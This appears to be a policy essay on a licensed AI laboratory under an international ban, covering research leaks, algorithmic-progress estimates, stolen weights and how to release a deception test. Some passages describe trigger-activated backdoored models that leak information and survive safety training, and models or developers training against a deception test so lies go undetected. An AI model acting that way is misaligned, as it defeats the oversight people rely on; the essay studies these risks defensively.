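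Information can also leak between employees of the same company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal parts of it to employees who have no right to see them, which would undo the company's efforts to compartmentalize its code. If any employee could get restricted code by asking the assistant, an outside spy would no longer need to recruit someone in the right compartment.

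For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to control the use of secret insights as training data from the second security level up. A company could keep a separate model for each compartment, but each model would know less and be less helpful, especially to researchers who need to combine ideas from different areas. It could also train its public model without any internal material, though some know-how might still get through if the internal model wrote training examples for the public one.

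A saboteur who can tamper with the training data might also train a model to behave normally until a particular word or date appears in its input, and then leak the information it holds. Anthropic researchers have shown that standard safety training can fail to remove this kind of hidden behavior. Their model inserted security flaws into code. It is less certain whether a spy could use the same approach to steal research, but security staff at leading AI companies told the RAND team that they were worried about this.

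A licensed laboratory could avoid most of these problems by never letting outsiders use its models. Competitors would then be unable to distill the models, question them about the laboratory's methods or measure how good they had become. The laboratory could still publish selected results after checking them. Spies and departing staff could still leak its work, and people outside would get far less benefit from the research.

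A laboratory that served the public would have to run its models on computers connected to the outside world and have more engineers maintain them. Since model weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them, each additional place they were stored would also need protection. The laboratory could reduce the danger by serving only customers whose identity it had checked, or by offering narrow systems without knowledge of AI research.

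Public access could weaken the prohibition. Distillation takes much less computing than training a leading model from scratch, so outsiders could use the laboratory's answers to make a small, legal model more capable without exceeding the computing limit that Hausenloy and colleagues propose.

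## What a leaked finding is worth to someone with little computing power

A leaked training method, like distillation, can help a legal training run produce a more capable model. How much it helps depends on how many operations it saves, and on whether it saves as large a share in a small run as in a large one.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A new method that gets the old result with half the operations counts as a twofold improvement. Most estimates include gains from better training data as well as from better algorithms.

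*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed halved about every eight months (plausibly five to 14), which is roughly a threefold fall each year. The estimate comes from a formula, fitted to test results for more than 200 language models, that separates the effect of better methods from the effect of larger models and more data. It covers only pre-training.

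Estimates for more recent years are mostly higher and even less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 38 tests on a single scale and estimated about sixfold a year. Their range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold, largely because they had only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series, for judging how much extra computing helps when the method stays the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and estimates about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a lower figure, 3.2-fold a year, based on the falling price of running open models,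 adjusted for cheaper hardware.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimated how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls after one developer has reached it, which is closer to what a regulator would want to know. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median estimate was a sixteenfold fall per year, and a weighted average was nearly sixtyfold. In one case, the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a larger Qwen model from seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training computing. The method is fragile, since its estimates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the level of ability. Scher's best guess is twentyfold per year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

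Followers can catch up faster than leaders advance because they can copy published methods and train on a better model's answers. A licensed laboratory that published little and kept its models private would remove most of these advantages. Outsiders' progress would then depend on how fast the laboratory improved its methods and how much of that leaked. A threefold improvement a year is a cautious figure for the laboratory, although one institution might well improve more slowly than today's whole industry.

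Some of the measured progress may not come from new algorithms. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are nearly six years apart, so a tenfold gain in efficiency each year would imply a millionfold gain between two models whose designs are not that different. Better data probably explains much of the measured progress. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared model designs and datasets from 2019 with much newer ones and found that most of the improvement came from the data. In 2019 developers could use a small collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 they had far larger collections, which they filtered with programs trained to predict which text would improve a model.

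A finished dataset can be nearly as hard to smuggle out as model weights. But a researcher can explain in a few minutes how to filter text, and outsiders could apply that method to the public web.

### How much computing it takes to invent a method

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing researchers had used to develop such methods. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open models when they came out. For each innovation, he added up the operations in all the training runs described in the paper that introduced it, and worked out how fast the researchers' hardware was.

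The experiments behind many of the innovations used very little computation in total. Those in the 2017 paper on the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s could repeat them in about an hour and a half at peak speed. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training runs because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only had to check that they worked. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Researchers used the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s to test one way of splitting a model across many machines.

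Barnett concluded that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap on total operations equal to those used to train GPT-2. None of the 36 innovations took as much as 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for a training run. Banning only large runs would therefore still let outsiders do a lot of useful research and test most leaked methods of this kind.

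The research took more resources than these totals include. Published papers seldom report failed experiments, and later teams often used much more to confirm that a method worked in large models. A leak could spare outsiders much of this work.

The figure for eight chips is also less certain than the one for total operations, because Barnett's table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Ten of the other 13 are among the 12 that used the most operations. A group with eight chips could probably have developed fewer than half of the 36 in a reasonable time, although researchers who had only eight chips would have used them more carefully.

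The study leaves out post-training and anything companies have kept secret, so it may not describe a licensed laboratory's best findings. It also found that the computing used to develop innovations that needed training runs grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, a typical one would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level would start to slow research outside licensed laboratories.

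### Methods that work best in large models

A method that is cheap to develop may still be of little use in a small training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the progress measured in the 2024 study, about 22,000-fold when compounded over eleven years. They trained small models, swapped modern components for older ones, and measured how much more computing the older versions needed. Most single changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, improved it only about eightfold together. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements still left the total below a hundredfold.

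Training models of different sizes revealed much of the missing progress. The LSTM, an older network design that the transformer replaced, needed about eight times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending that trend to about 10^22 FLOP, the figure used for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving in computing from switching to the transformer. A better rule for dividing computing between a bigger model and more training data reduced the computing needed by a further factor of 3.7 at that scale.

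Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement in total, and these two changes made up 88 percent of it, measured in logarithms because improvements multiply. Two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, so each counts as half of it.

At 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 can perform in about ten seconds, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only twentyfold, less than chips improved over a similar period. If a licensed laboratory's best findings are like the transformer, which helps more at larger scales, a leak would help a group with a few chips much less than a government with a hidden data center.

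But outsiders with 10^24 FLOP would not be small by this standard. Their runs would be about 75 times larger than those for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 352-fold gain, so an invention like the transformer would be extremely valuable to them.

The extrapolation is also a weak point. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and Epoch AI describes the study as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The researchers did not run their own tests of changes in data, and they left out everything after 2023, including reasoning models. If better data improves small models as much as large ones, small groups have gained more from recent progress than the study suggests. Still, the basic finding that the transformer's advantage grows with size comes from direct measurements.

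Methods that work best in large models are hard to discover without large models, because they may look unimpressive in small tests. Outsiders under a ban would be unlikely to find these methods, so a leak might be their only way to learn of them. The findings a small group could use most easily are the ones it would have had the best chance of discovering itself.

### An illustration: closing a hundredfold gap

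Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train when a ban begins. This is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs already exceed that. Suppose also that outsiders can perform 10^24 FLOP without getting caught. They are then short by a factor of 100.

Now let the licensed laboratory improve its methods threefold a year, and let every improvement leak immediately and work equally well for outsiders. After t years the dangerous model takes only 10^26 / 3^t FLOP to train. Outsiders can train it once 3^t reaches 100:

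t = log 100 / log 3 = 2 / 0.477 ≈ 4.2 years

If only a third of the progress leaks, measured in logarithms, the outsiders' methods improve by a factor of 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, each year. Closing the gap then takes three times as long:

t = log 100 / (log 3 / 3) = 2 / 0.159 ≈ 12.6 years

The next table changes only the laboratory's rate of improvement, using some of the higher estimates.

| Laboratory's improvement per year | Years to close the gap if everything leaks | Years if a third leaks |
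|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 20-fold | 1.5 | 4.6 |

A laboratory that improved training efficiency twentyfold a year and kept two-thirds of its progress secret would delay outsiders hardly any longer than one that improved it threefold and kept nothing secret. Good security can therefore fail to preserve the ban if the laboratory makes training more efficient very quickly.

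The calculation assumes that the laboratory's methods help outsiders as much as they help the laboratory. If they help only half as much in smaller runs, again measured in logarithms, a complete leak at threefold a year takes 8.4 years to close the gap instead of 4.2. Outsiders' own discoveries and better chips would shorten all these times. Governments could lengthen them by finding more of the hidden chips, and cutting the outsiders' computing to a third would add one year to the 4.2.

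Progress is also less smooth than the formula implies. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A leaked finding that saved as much computing would close more than 40 percent of the gap.

Even 10^24 FLOP is a lot for a very small group. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that speed, they would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 200 years to reach 10^26, so the group would need the whole hundredfold improvement just to finish the dangerous model in two years.

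### Why stolen weights are worth more to a small group

A thief who has the weights needs no training run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, and sixteen H100s have nearly 1.3 terabytes of memory. If the laboratory's model were a similar size, the group that needed two years for a run of 10^24 FLOP could close the hundredfold gap almost immediately by using the stolen model.

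With so few chips, the group could run only a limited number of copies of the stolen model, and having that model would not enable it to build better ones. A government with a large hidden data center might therefore prefer a leaked training method in the long run, especially one that worked best in large models. Stolen weights now lose much of their value within months because better models keep appearing, but under a ban they would probably stay valuable for longer.

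The weights can also reduce the computing power needed for later training, because the thief can use the stolen model as a teacher. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Barnett warns that a stolen model able to do AI research could also speed up algorithmic progress without any further large training runs.

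After a method leaks, inspectors can still look for the large training runs that use it, but they have much less to look for when weights are stolen. Barnett adds that nobody yet has a reliable way to verify that every copy of a model is gone, so even if the police caught the thief, other governments could not be sure that no copies remained.

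## Deciding which findings a licensed AI laboratory may release

A licensed laboratory could also give away a training method by choosing to publish a safety result without realizing what else it could be used for. Publishing nothing would avoid this, but the laboratory's safety research would then help nobody outside. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that researchers outside their consortium might work on basic safety problems, such as understanding what happens inside a model. These researchers would need some of the consortium's results, and they might make dual-use findings of their own.

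Nobody can reliably tell in advance which safety results are dual-use. Nate Soares (2018), then the head of MIRI, illustrated this in *2018 Update* with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives every result an upper and a lower bound, so users know how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, so a safety result like it would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering programs that can. Soares thought that a real understanding of how to make AI safe could turn out like either one, and that it was very hard to know what might follow from an insight five or ten years later.

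### Safety research that made AI more useful

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers the second scores highly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, used an early version to teach a simulated robot to backflip with only about 900 human judgments. They were partly trying to solve a safety problem, since people often can't write down exactly what they want an AI system to do.

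In early 2022 OpenAI described how it had used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Late that year the company released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, and RLHF became a standard part of building commercial models.

This is strong evidence that safety research can make AI products much more useful, but weaker evidence that publishing the method sped up AI. OpenAI's comparison measured which answers people liked, and some of the improvement came from simply training the model on good examples. Google was also teaching models to follow instructions without RLHF, so useful chatbots would probably have appeared anyway, perhaps somewhat later. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he still stood behind the work. A review board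 reading the 2017 paper, which showed a robot doing backflips, would have had little reason to expect ChatGPT.

The evidence from interpretability, the study of how a trained model produces its answers, is less clear. Anthropic researchers found that language models contain mechanisms they called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will follow again. In December 2022 another group cited this work as an inspiration for H3, a network design that handles long texts with less computation. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the work of comparing words grows with the square of the text's length, n², in a transformer, but as n log n in H3. A text ten times as long therefore takes a hundred times as much work in a transformer but only somewhat more than ten times as much in H3.

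In the discussion of that case study, one researcher replied that no interpretability finding had led to a real advance in capabilities, least of all one that lasted as models grew. That now looks too confident, because Mamba, a design from the end of 2023, reuses part of H3's structure, and Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba with the transformer's attention mechanism. But H3's designers had many other sources of ideas, and nobody has shown that they needed the work on induction heads. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published on a Stanford University website, claims more broadly that sustained study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. However, it counts engineers' informal analysis as interpretability, so it is weaker evidence about research done for safety.

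In early 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked several alignment researchers whether the field should publish its interpretability work. Hobbhahn and Chan thought the past was a poor guide, because interpretability had rarely made models more capable or much safer, and both might change once the tools improved. One of the researchers, Lucius Bushnaq, thought that alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand. Anyone who could do that would probably also know how to build better models.

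Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few findings to have most of the effect, good or bad. A laboratory that has published five minor results without harm therefore has little reason to assume a major one will be harmless.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would restrict

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains the most detailed rules so far for deciding which AI research is too dangerous. MIRI wrote it for a general halt in which no laboratory is licensed, but a licensed laboratory would need similar rules.

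The draft restricts research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing it needs, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. An international technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research if they let the body monitor and review it, but nobody could do prohibited research.

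The draft would also forbid governments to help with prohibited research, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it, and would require them to stop people in their countries from doing it. It lists many kinds of help because a company in one country might hire someone in a second to run chips in a third, and MIRI wanted each of the three governments to be responsible for its part.

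These rules depend on what a finding does, so a researcher's good intentions would not exempt it. The technical body could allow unusually large training runs for safety evaluations, but that exception does not cover the research restrictions, so a safety technique that also made training much cheaper would still be restricted. Officials would have to decide what counts as "significantly" or "dramatically", and that judgment can change a lot in five years, as it did for RLHF.

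The draft has a second safeguard in case a dangerous method gets out. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so publishing a new method would not make it lawful to use at that scale. Smaller runs would need no approval.

Someone doing permitted research might also accidentally discover something prohibited. Each country would set up a secure way to report and contain such discoveries, and would pass the reports to the technical body's research division. This is sensible because a researcher with no safe way to report a discovery might hide it or discuss it with the wrong person. But every member country would have a representative in that division, and the technical body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received. The system could therefore give the most dangerous accidental discoveries to the two governments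 best able to use them. In a safer version, countries might report only that a discovery had happened and what kind it was, and keep the details sealed where the researcher made it.

### Review before the work and before publication

Scher, who also worked on the draft, lists 28 ways to check that researchers obey such rules, two of which directly concern controlled research. One is pre-registration, which would require organizations to submit their research plans before starting. This would mainly catch people about to break the rules by accident. It would also make it hard for anyone who did prohibited work without registering it to claim a misunderstanding.

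Under pre-publication review, researchers would submit their results to officials, who would check before publication that the work was not prohibited. Many AI researchers now put their code online as they write it, and Scher notes that this would have to change in high-risk areas. Otherwise the method could be public months before reviewers saw a paper about it.

Scher admits that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Software could make the reviews faster than those that medical researchers go through, but speed would not solve this problem. A program can recognize a method already on a prohibited list, but it would have much more trouble recognizing that a new result about robots will one day improve chatbots. Scher informally ranks the two measures seventh and eighth of twelve for organizations that governments already know about, well below automated checks of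 the organizations' code.

Scher also proposes that AI organizations keep their existing algorithms and data secret, but concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small and hard to protect. According to Scher, withholding them would delay secret projects at first but would not give lasting assurance that those projects had not advanced.

Scher's last concern is that officials could abuse these powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, and that even well-meaning officials could apply the rules badly. A licensed laboratory would also have reason to misuse a review, because it could lose its license over a paper showing that its models were unsafe. The people who decide whether to release such a paper should therefore not work for the laboratory.

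### Five ways to release a test for deception

Suppose a licensed laboratory develops a test that detects when a model is lying. Its researchers recorded what happens inside a model when it answers truthfully and when it lies on instruction, then trained a small program to tell the difference. Developers of smaller, legal models want to use the test, and the public wants to know whether it works. The laboratory could release it in at least five ways.

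| Way of releasing it | What outsiders learn | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | How the test works, with code and data | Everything, including how it performs on their own models |
| Results without methods | That the test exists, and how accurate the laboratory says it is | Almost nothing |
| Delay, then full publication | Nothing at first, then everything | Nothing at first, then everything |
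| Sharing with cleared reviewers | The reviewers' verdict | Very little, though the reviewers can check everything |
| Outside use without the workings | The test's verdict on models they submit | How often it is right when they already know the answer |

Publishing a test for deception in full makes its mistakes easiest to find but could ruin the test. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that developers might train their models against a public test. A developer who kept training until the test no longer detected deception might end up with a model that still lied in ways the test missed. Future models might also read about how people test them. The laboratory could not undo the publication if any of this happened.

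If a laboratory published only the results of a test, the test would stay effective for longer, but nobody else could tell whether the results were right. Interpretability researchers have already had trouble with this. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior in a model. A third study found that each was partly correct but that differences in method made them impossible to compare, which nobody could have worked out from the conclusions alone.

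Delaying a release only postpones the problem unless someone uses the time to prepare, as software companies do when they repair a flaw before it becomes public. The laboratory could use the delay to test every existing model before developers can train against the test, and to develop a second test that it keeps private.

Cleared reviewers could repeat the whole experiment, but only with access to the laboratory's models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) thought a separate international project for safety research might struggle to get such access. They also doubted that it was worth taking safety researchers away from the leading laboratories. Those researchers might also be in demand as reviewers. A small group of reviewers that relied on the laboratory for access might hesitate to criticize it.

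If outsiders could use the test without seeing how it worked, they could at least measure its accuracy. Suppose they prepare 100 answers that they know to be lies, and the test catches all of them. A test that missed 3 percent of such lies would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.97^100) of catching all 100, so they could be fairly confident that this one misses less than 3 percent. But they would know this only for the kinds of lies they had thought of.

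A dishonest developer could also submit thousands of answers and use the verdicts to train its model to pass. The laboratory could make this harder by giving a single verdict on each finished model. Similarly, under MIRI's draft, the technical body would test models itself and could give governments only a summary of the results.

For this finding, I would let cleared reviewers examine it, give outsiders limited use of it, and publish the error rates the reviewers confirmed. Hobbhahn and Chan think detection methods are less likely than basic insights into how networks work to make AI more capable, so the main reason for secrecy is to keep the test effective. If the finding were a cheaper way to train models, outsiders would have much less need to use it, and the laboratory might share it only with the reviewers.

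### The argument over openness

Computer security experts have argued about secrecy for much longer than AI researchers have. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy stole the whole system. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it leaves flaws in place and keeps other designers from learning to avoid them. By this reasoning, a test for deception was never very good if it stops working once developers understand it.

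An advocate of secrecy could answer that a cipher has a key, which its users can keep secret and change, while a test for deception has no obvious equivalent. The laboratory could keep part of its test private, just as some AI benchmarks have private questions, but this would not help if knowing the general method were enough to defeat the test.

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private unless it had a specific reason to release it. Soares worried that a deeper understanding of AI might help people build more powerful systems, but he also had other reasons. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding some ideas because they would first have to consider whether those ideas were dangerous. They reported that they could think more freely in meetings where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Secrecy also saved them the time they would have spent explaining half-finished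 ideas to people who, in Soares's experience, got little out of them. MIRI could still publish later, when it better understood what it had found.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, to get useful criticism, and to show donors that its work deserved support. Researchers elsewhere would miss out on its ideas. If MIRI waited too long to release its results, others would have less time to build on them and might waste effort discovering the same things.

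At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the research had largely failed and that it was changing direction. Secrecy may not have been to blame, since most ambitious research fails. But outsiders cannot learn much from the failure, because they never saw most of the work. The benefits of secrecy are also hard to assess, because the evidence for them is MIRI researchers' own accounts of how they felt.

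A licensed laboratory would have more to lose from such a policy than MIRI did. MIRI was one small group among many, and anyone who disagreed with it could try something else. If only one laboratory may study the most advanced models, nobody outside can repeat its experiments, and a mistake could go unnoticed for years. But its findings would probably be far more useful than MIRI's abstract mathematics to someone trying to build a dangerous system.

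Both sides of the debate over publishing interpretability research accepted that many more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. In the discussion under Hobbhahn and Chan's post *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, one researcher took this as a reason to publish, because a small field gains a lot from each new idea and recruit, while a large one gains little. Critics took it as a reason not to publish, because most readers of a paper would be trying to improve AI's abilities and would find those uses first.

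Both arguments can be right about different findings. Someone in the discussion of the H3 case study pointed out that one more way to make AI more capable may not matter much when many already exist, whereas a single workable idea could matter a great deal for a problem nobody knows how to solve. This favors publishing ordinary results, but it does not justify publishing a rare insight like the transformer.

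Supporters of openness also argued that interpretability needs good software as well as insights, and that software improves when thousands of people use it and complain about it. One of them, who writes as 1a3orn, would rather have AI's abilities arrive six months sooner if everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. That trade might be reasonable when companies are already competing to build more powerful AI. It would be harder to defend under a ban meant to stop AI from becoming more capable, though it could still make sense for tools that work on small, legal models.

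Stephen Casper, another of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, wrote that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. He also thought that people who do risky work should have no financial stake in the result. A licensed laboratory could easily adopt the rule about financial stakes. Avoiding work that is too risky to publish would defeat much of its purpose, since its supporters want it to do dangerous research where fewer people can misuse the results.

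Secrecy would also affect who holds power. MIRI's draft warns that if a company built a superintelligence that did what it was told, perhaps one to ten people would control it. A secretive licensed laboratory might put an equally small group in charge, with few outsiders able to tell what they were doing. Hall and colleagues argue that people need ways to trust a technology they cannot avoid, even if most will never understand it. Advocates of secrecy can reply that publishing training methods would give power to whoever was most willing to break the ban. The public can hold a laboratory to account without knowing its methods, but it does need to know what the models can do, who can use them, what has gone wrong, and whether independent reviewers agree with the laboratory.

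### When a refusal gives something away

Reviewers can reveal a secret by protecting it, much as the silence of American physicists told Flerov that they were working on a bomb. Suppose that a laboratory has written one paper on each of 20 topics, and one of them contains a dangerous discovery. It always withholds that paper. For ordinary reasons, such as poor results, it also withholds 5 percent of the harmless ones. Before the papers come out, an outsider would give each topic a 5 percent chance of being the dangerous one. If a particular paper fails to appear, the chance that it is the dangerous one becomes

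0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 51 percent.

If the laboratory also withheld half of its harmless papers, the chance that a missing paper was dangerous would be only about 10 percent, but the world would lose half of the laboratory's harmless research. MIRI's policy of keeping nearly everything private solves the problem completely but loses even more. Delaying every paper by the same period would lose less, and outsiders could infer nothing from a missing paper until the period was over. The laboratory should also keep its list of registered research plans secret, because outsiders can notice a missing paper only if they were expecting it.

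The rules themselves can give hints about restricted findings. Under MIRI's draft, the research division would have to answer researchers' questions about what is restricted. Honest researchers need these answers, but someone could ask about one idea after another to learn which ones officials took seriously. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, for up to 30 days, before the governments in charge had to approve the change. Rivals would infer from a sudden ban on an obscure subject that someone had found something there. Officials could hide the reason by restricting a much broader area, but this would interrupt a larger amount of harmless work.

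### When staff leave or the license ends

A decision not to publish a finding binds people only while someone can enforce it. A researcher who resigns because the laboratory is hiding a safety problem may feel obliged to make it public, and may also know dangerous methods. MIRI's draft would cancel any non-disclosure agreement that stopped people from reporting violations or serious risks of human extinction to the technical body or a member government. It would also protect people who make these reports from retaliation and offer them asylum. A licensed laboratory should have a similar rule, so that its staff can report a danger without publishing the method behind it. If officials ignored the report, however, the researcher might still go to the press.

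The draft would also let inspectors interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects and track their employment. This might reveal that a former employee had joined a suspicious company, but it would not reveal what that person had told a friend.

Governments might end a license if the laboratory broke the rules, its host country left the agreement, or they no longer thought the ban was necessary. If a country left, MIRI's draft, for example, would require it to give 12 months' notice and then give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or let inspectors disable them. Its scientists would still know what they had learned. If the laboratory were in that country, the other members would lose control of its unpublished findings along with the power to inspect it.

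The license should specify in advance who takes over the laboratory's files and model weights, who destroys any other copies, and who may release the findings later. It should also specify who has the authority to tell former staff what they may discuss. If governments closed the laboratory for misconduct, they would also have to keep its safety records, because the people who had broken the rules would have the strongest reason to destroy them.
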